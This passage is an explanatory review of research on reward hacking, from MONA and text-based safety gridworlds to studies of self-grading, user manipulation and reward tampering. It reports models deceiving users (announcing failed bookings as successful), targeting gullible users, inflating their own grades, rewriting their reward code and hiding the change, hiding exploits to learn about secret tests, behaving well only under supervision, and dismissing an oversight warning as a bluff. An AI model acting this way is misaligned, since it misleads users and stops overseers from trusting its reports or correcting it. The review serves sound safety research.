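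Lindner and Filan agreed that the risk lies with an overseer who correctly predicts a high reward but doesn't see how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward will not approve of the steps towards it, and one who foresees both the reward and the hack will disapprove. Lindner thought it uncommon for an overseer to foresee the reward but not the hack. Filan suggested that this could happen whenever the agent hands work to another optimiser, such as a company or a computer program, because the overseer may be confident that the other system will meet its target without knowing how.

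A hack and honest work can also earn the same approval, as in one of MONA's experiments with language models. A model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code that must pass them. A second model scores the tests for correctness but not coverage. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked for a function to sort a list, for example, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, it wrote working code.

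Filan asked why MONA avoided the trivial tests if they were just as correct. Lindner thought the scoring model probably scored more thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He also thought the model being trained did not tend to write trivial tests at first. Short-sighted training had removed the reward for writing trivial tests, but something else had to make the better tests more likely.

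Neither side disputes that a capable model may still plan ahead after short-sighted training, or that it may pursue aims the training did not give it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes one incentive for multi-step reward hacking but does not guarantee that the agent will never do it.

### From predicted to achieved outcomes

The dispute turns largely on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways, roughly from safest to least safe.

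| Basis of the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent misses good actions whose use the overseer cannot see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high reward and not mention that it comes from a hack |
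| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and the result sets the score | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The method has become ordinary reinforcement learning |

Further down the list, the agent can learn better strategies that the overseer would not have thought of, but also worse ones. The paper's example of what MONA might give up is a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which baffled expert players and later proved brilliant. Filan doubted that MONA would have to give up this move, since strong players took it seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program on approval based on a good amateur's judgement of positions, to measure how far it could surpass the amateur.

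Approval training also becomes more like ordinary reward training when the overseer waits to see several steps before scoring any of them. If the later steps mislead the overseer into thinking things are going well, the earlier steps also get credit, as they would in ordinary training.

MONA's other language-model experiment tested approval based on outcomes. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from its summary alone. The experimenters arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses did so only 70 per cent of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

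With ordinary training, the model exceeded this limit by describing the same finances more favourably for one nationality than for the other. With MONA, it reached about 0.4, and changing an applicant's stated nationality did not affect its decisions. In both cases, a monitor that looked for references to nationality in the summaries found almost none.

The team then changed only the source of the approval. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The training was still short-sighted, and using a separate decision-maker removed the reward for cooperating with the model's own later self. The model still learned to convey nationality through its tone, because summaries that did so led the frozen copy to the right answer more often and so earned more approval.

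## Experiments with language models

A Q-learning agent starts with an empty table and finds a shortcut or a bucket only by trial and error. A language model has already been trained on text about mazes, goals and lava, so it can play a board competently, or exploit a flaw in it, on the first attempt. Its behaviour is also harder to interpret, because a move may reflect the reward, the instructions or an inference about the board's purpose.

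### The safety gridworlds as text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao converted nine environments of the 2017 suite into text. At each step, the model receives the board as rows of characters, along with its last four observations and moves. The prompt identifies the model as the letter A and lists its possible moves as up, down, left and right. The prompts printed in the paper don't mention the task, the reward or safety, because Çağatan and Zhao did not want a model to recognise a familiar test and imitate the safe answer.

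The experiments used four language models without further training and ran for 100 episodes of at most 50 steps on each board. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a Chinese model that reasons at length before each move.

| Environment | Model | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| | Qwen3-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 |
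| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| | Qwen3-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| | Qwen3-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | GPT-5-mini | −33.36 | −17.77 |
| | Qwen3-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gap in Absent Supervisor as reward hacking. Crossing the yellow tile without a supervisor lowers only the true reward, by 30, so GPT-5-mini's gap of 14.70 means it did so in 49 per cent of episodes, or nearly every time the supervisor was absent. But the models also took this shortcut when the supervisor was present. Always taking the shortcut yields an average observed reward of 32, less than the 41 that the long route yields under both rewards, so GPT-5-mini lost observed reward as well as true reward. It behaved like an agent with no information about the tile's effect, which the prompt did not explain.

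One safe-looking result also came from a misunderstanding. In Safe Interruptibility, a corridor may freeze the agent, and a button prevents this. A safe agent leaves the button alone. Qwen3-Thinking did so and earned nearly the highest possible true reward, but its written reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile, marked I, for an item to collect. When it walked onto the tile and the interruption stopped it, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

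Because the prompts withheld the task, a low score could simply mean that a model had guessed the task wrongly. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a version without long reasoning, to complete laps in Boat Race. Its true reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They stress that this is still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-Thinking earned without being told the goal, and conclude that the missing instruction is not the main cause of the failures. However, the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models' scores. The rest may reflect a difference in reasoning ability, and the test covered only one model on one board.

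### Why training locks in the shortcut

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that runs several episodes from the same start, here four, and scores each one against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_4)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_4)}$$

Training makes the moves in an episode more likely if its score A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

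Suppose the supervisor is present, three episodes take the shortcut for a return of 17, and the fourth wanders until time runs out for −50. The shortcuts score +0.58 and the wandering episode scores −1.73, so training reinforces the shortcut even though the supervisor punished it. If the fourth episode had taken the long route for a return of 41, it would have scored +1.73 and the shortcuts −0.58. But a model that can already read the board heads straight for the goal, so it rarely tries the long route, which a less capable learner might find by accident. Once all four episodes take the shortcut, they all score zero and training doesn't correct the behavior.

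All four models scored near the floor before training. Afterwards, the larger ones had roughly these scores:

| Environment | Model | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7B, two of three runs | 25 | 10 |
| | 14B, unfinished run | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race | 7B and 14B | 22 | 0 |

The 14B result in Absent Supervisor does not seem to fit the lock-in that Çağatan and Zhao describe at every size. A model that always takes the shortcut cannot average more than about 32 in observed reward. The 14B model reached 40, so it must often have taken the long route when the supervisor was present. Its gap of 15 is what an agent would get by taking the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. A model that always did both would score 44 and 29. The largest model therefore seems to have come closest to behaving well only under supervision, which is the behaviour the board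 was designed to detect.

Failure to explore cannot be the whole explanation in Boat Race, because moving on and off one arrow earns exactly as much observed reward as racing. Even if one of the episodes completed a lap, GRPO would not reinforce it more strongly than the back-and-forth movement.

Some of the trained models headed for the water in Island Navigation. Entering the water ends the episode, as reaching the goal does, and the models treated the water as the goal. Drowning on the third step scores −3 and wandering for 50 steps scores −50, so GRPO reinforced drowning. The 1.5B, 3B and 7B models all learned this, while one run of the 14B model learned to reach the goal. The untrained models' average scores were between −2 and −8, which suggests that the observed reward left out the 50-point penalty for drowning, as it does in the released code, although Çağatan and Zhao treat the observed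 and true rewards in this environment as equal. With the penalty, drowning would have scored −53, slightly worse than wandering.

Several changes to the training did not help. Comparing individual steps instead of whole episodes led to the same behaviour, as did showing the model ten past steps instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. A small bonus for varied output made almost no difference, and a larger one made the output incoherent. On the board with shifting lava, where the observed reward does penalise touching the lava, training succeeded at every size.

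### Learning hazards from one-bit warnings

A separate warning can also reveal a hazard to the agent. In Gallego's *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, a language model rewrites its own instructions while its weights stay fixed. The instructions begin as "Navigate to the target efficiently." The model plays three episodes, then reads a record of its moves, its observed rewards and any steps that triggered a danger warning. It then writes up to ten rules to guide the next three episodes. After three rounds, Gallego compared the results with those of a model that received no warnings and a model whose instructions stayed fixed. The table gives the median true reward over three runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

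| Environment | With warnings | Reward only | Fixed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Off Switch (Safe Interruptibility) | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Absent Supervisor | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat Race | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and Gold | 44 | 44 | −4 |

In Side Effects, the agent must push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. After one round, the model had inferred that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and from the west was safe. In Absent Supervisor, it wrote a rule to treat high reward from crossing the tile as a trap. The paper's text reports a true reward of 41 on that board for both models tested, but the results table gives this median only for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which also reached it without warnings.

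Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone encourages reward hacking. The Boat Race result does not support this, because the observed reward fell along with the true reward, from 10 to −5. The model had begun driving the wrong way round, which scores badly on both measures. The comparison was also unfair to the model without warnings, because its feedback after every episode included "No safety warnings", even when it had done something dangerous.

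Unlike Çağatan and Zhao, Gallego explained the layout, the moves and the visible rewards. With minimal prompts, the models could not find alternative routes and learned nothing from the warnings. This suggests that some of the failures on the unexplained text boards occurred because the models did not understand the boards.

A model can also write a correct rule for the wrong reason. In Off Switch, the model wrote that the button was "a dangerous hazard". This keeps the model off the button on that board, but the rule leaves out the fact that the button disables an interruption, so it may not carry over to an off switch that looks different.

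Gallego also tested false alarms. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, the true reward fell by 15 per cent on average. In Absent Supervisor it fell from 41 to 17 once the false-alarm rate reached 20 per cent, although the main results suggest that the 41 was high by chance. The experiments did not include missed warnings, which more closely resemble an overseer approving of a bad state.

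The same method worked on five short office tasks written to match the grids. In the office version of Boat Race, the model handles ten support tickets. Resolving a ticket earns 1 point of both observed and true reward, while closing it without solving the problem raises observed reward by 3 points and lowers true reward by 1. With fixed instructions, both models closed all ten tickets without solving the problems, for an observed reward of 30 and a true reward of −10. With warnings, they resolved all ten.

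### Models that grade themselves

A model that grades its own work and receives the grade as its reward can tamper in a single step. Africa and Ting tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. They compared three kinds of training, each lasting 500 rounds:

- *Control*: the model answers, and an external score is its reward.
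- *Honest*: the model answers and grades itself, but the external score is still its reward.
- *Selfgrade*: the model answers and grades itself, and the grade is its reward.

On the summarization task, the Selfgrade version of Llama soon gave itself about 0.95 out of 1, while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the Control version. Once a model gives nearly every answer the top grade, good and bad answers earn the same reward, so training on that reward can no longer improve its summaries.

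In the Honest version, where the model had no incentive to inflate its grades, its grades for summaries still exceeded the external score by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 for Selfgrade. Control over the reward therefore accounts for less than half of the excess in Selfgrade. Some of the rest may not be overconfidence, because the external score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text, and a good summary can share few of them.

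Inflation was milder where answers were clearly right or wrong, at about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral answered 75 per cent of the arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades, so models that tampered did not always stop doing the task. In the Honest version, inflation on arithmetic and film reviews was close to zero or negative, which is the clearest evidence that the link between grade and reward caused the inflation seen elsewhere.

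### Feedback from users who can be swayed

When approval comes from people, a model can raise its reward by manipulating them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely well at first.

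The conversations reproduce several failures from the theory. When a user wanted support for a bad habit, the model learned to encourage it because agreement earned an immediate high rating. When a user was undecided, the model learned to play down the risks. Simulated users then took the harmful action, enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation, so the model gained by changing the person who judged it. In a booking task, the reservation system returned an error that the user could not see, and the model learned to announce a successful booking. Lang and colleagues' agent similarly hides its error messages. Training with a short horizon, as in MONA, would remove the credit for better ratings later, but the model could still win immediate approval by agreeing or lying.

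Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users in the bad-habit conversations "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful encouragement. The trained model encouraged those users and gave the others sensible advice.

Even if only 2% of users are gameable, a model can gain by targeting them. Suppose harmful encouragement earns 1 point more than good advice from a gameable user and 1 point less from anyone else (these point values are invented). Encouraging everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation, so a model that could not tell users apart would do better to give good advice. A model that can tell them apart gains an average of 0.02 points per conversation by encouraging only the gameable users. Similarly, the shortcut in Absent Supervisor benefits only an agent that can see whether the supervisor is there.

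The cue was easy to find because the model received a user history that described traits such as gullibility. Further tests, in which half of the users were gameable, replaced these descriptions with arbitrary traits or subtle differences in the opening message. The model could still learn to target the gameable users, though sometimes less reliably.

The remedies had mixed results:

- *Adding safety examples to the training.* Even when they made up 75 per cent of the data, the harmful behaviour barely decreased. The models nonetheless scored better on standard safety tests.
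- *Using another language model to discard harmful conversations.* This often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it warned a film fan that subtitles can be tiring.

On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, a model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as the original model. The tests did not contain the cues that set off its behaviour.

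The experimenters designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the study does not measure how common such users are. It does show that their rarity offers little protection when a model can recognise them.

### From flattery to reward tampering

A model that learns to flatter users can also go on to tamper with its own reward. In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, first by echoing a user's political views and later by marking unfinished checklist items as done. They then gave it access to a copy of its own training code, which it had never seen during training. In 45 of 32,768 trials, the model rewrote its reward, and in seven of those it also altered a file to hide the change. A model that had not been trained on the series did not try to rewrite its reward in any of 100,000 trials.

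Later training the model not to flatter greatly reduced the tampering but did not end it. The tampering rate was only about 0.14 per cent, even though the researchers had told the model that it was in training and given it a private place to plan. They made no claim about models then in everyday use.

Later studies have found stronger effects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. It also describes a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. This is evidence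 that the model gamed its tests, but not that it rewrote its own reward.

Reward hacking spreads more easily in some models than in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* introduces a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless prompted to look for them. In a separate test, after training on examples, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried reward hacking over to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

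### Whether the reward becomes the aim

We can't tell from these results whether training on approval produces an agent that seeks approval, and there is a good argument that it need not. In policy-gradient training, reward is a number that determines how strongly the training algorithm reinforces what the agent has just done. The agent doesn't have to receive the reward as an input, predict it or have any concept of it. Çağatan and Zhao's models learned the shortcut from prompts that never mentioned a reward, and "go to G by the shortest path" and "get the most reward" are equally good descriptions of what most of them learned. Højmark and colleagues, citing a 2022 argument by Turner, agree that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward. For example, it might learn to skip difficult software tests as a fixed habit.

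Williams and colleagues' models partly fit this description. Given a private scratchpad, some of them wrote plans to manipulate users, but more often they wrote rationalizations for whatever behavior training had rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues, however, expect large-scale reinforcement learning to favour reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader (any process that scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their argument depends on varied training. Across thousands of tasks with different scoring rules, no fixed habit works everywhere, but working out what the grader rewards and supplying it works on nearly all of them. On a single gridworld board, simply going to square G earns just as much reward. Gridworld training on one fixed reward is therefore a poor guide to whether reward-seeking will appear.

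In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied its o3 model during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about reward, hidden tests and oversight, even on tasks where its reasoning did not get longer. On many alignment tests, its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high.

Safety training had uneven effects. On a task that tempted the model to falsify records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight on this task or had only stopped writing about it. On an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. On a test where a high score would block the model's release, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5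 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Written reasoning is an unreliable guide for another reason too, because a model can mention its grader and then ignore it. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead measured whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
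2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, without restating the preferences.

If R is how often a copy shows behaviour f, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other wants not-}f)-R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{other wants } f)$$

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the second authority's. The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too and adopt it to suit users. Early trials without a second authority failed for this reason.

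In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it cannot finish the work without the tool. The table shows how often two versions of o3 from the same training run, both without safety training, broke the promise.

| Version | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
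| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards finishing as it did before reading any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed the rate much more. This is what one would expect if the model already assumed that graders reward finished work. In a task about falsifying reports, the difference was also small for the early version and large for the late version.

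Højmark and colleagues repeated the measurement with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on some tasks but doubtful on others.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The tendency to side with the grader on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the change suggests something broader than a habit of cheating in one way.

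To check the measure, the team trained three models: one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right authority for the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. The model trained to please the user still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, which the team attributes to weak training and a bias in the original model.

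The o3 evidence comes from one training run, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The team had to revise its documents and training repeatedly before the measurement worked, so a result of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret. The grader in the documents is an automated program that scores code, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on a person's approval.

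### Reward hints against instructions

A simpler test puts the conflict between instructions and reward in the prompt. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the model is told to give one kind of number, but a stray field in the prompt contains a hint that an odd number will earn reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model, which had been through safety training. The late version followed the hint even when it was written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being very hard to reason in.

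The model ignored the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss", and over training it became more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade". This suggests that it was not simply treating any conspicuous hint as part of the puzzle. The late version sometimes followed the hint even after the prompt had said that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted, so confusion about the instructions does not explain everything. When warned that a person would read its reasoning after any violation, it sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff.

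Commenters on the post disagree about why the model wants the reward. It might value reward for its own sake, or to protect some other goal from being trained away. One commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such a crude trick, because the trick exposes its misalignment for almost no gain. The opposing view is that the model had little reason to hide, because nothing in its training so far had punished it for openly chasing reward, and developers seldom retrain a model heavily over such a small offence. Højmark and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish between the two motives, since both kinds of model would side with the grader while it was scoring them. They would probably differ once the grader no longer had power over them.
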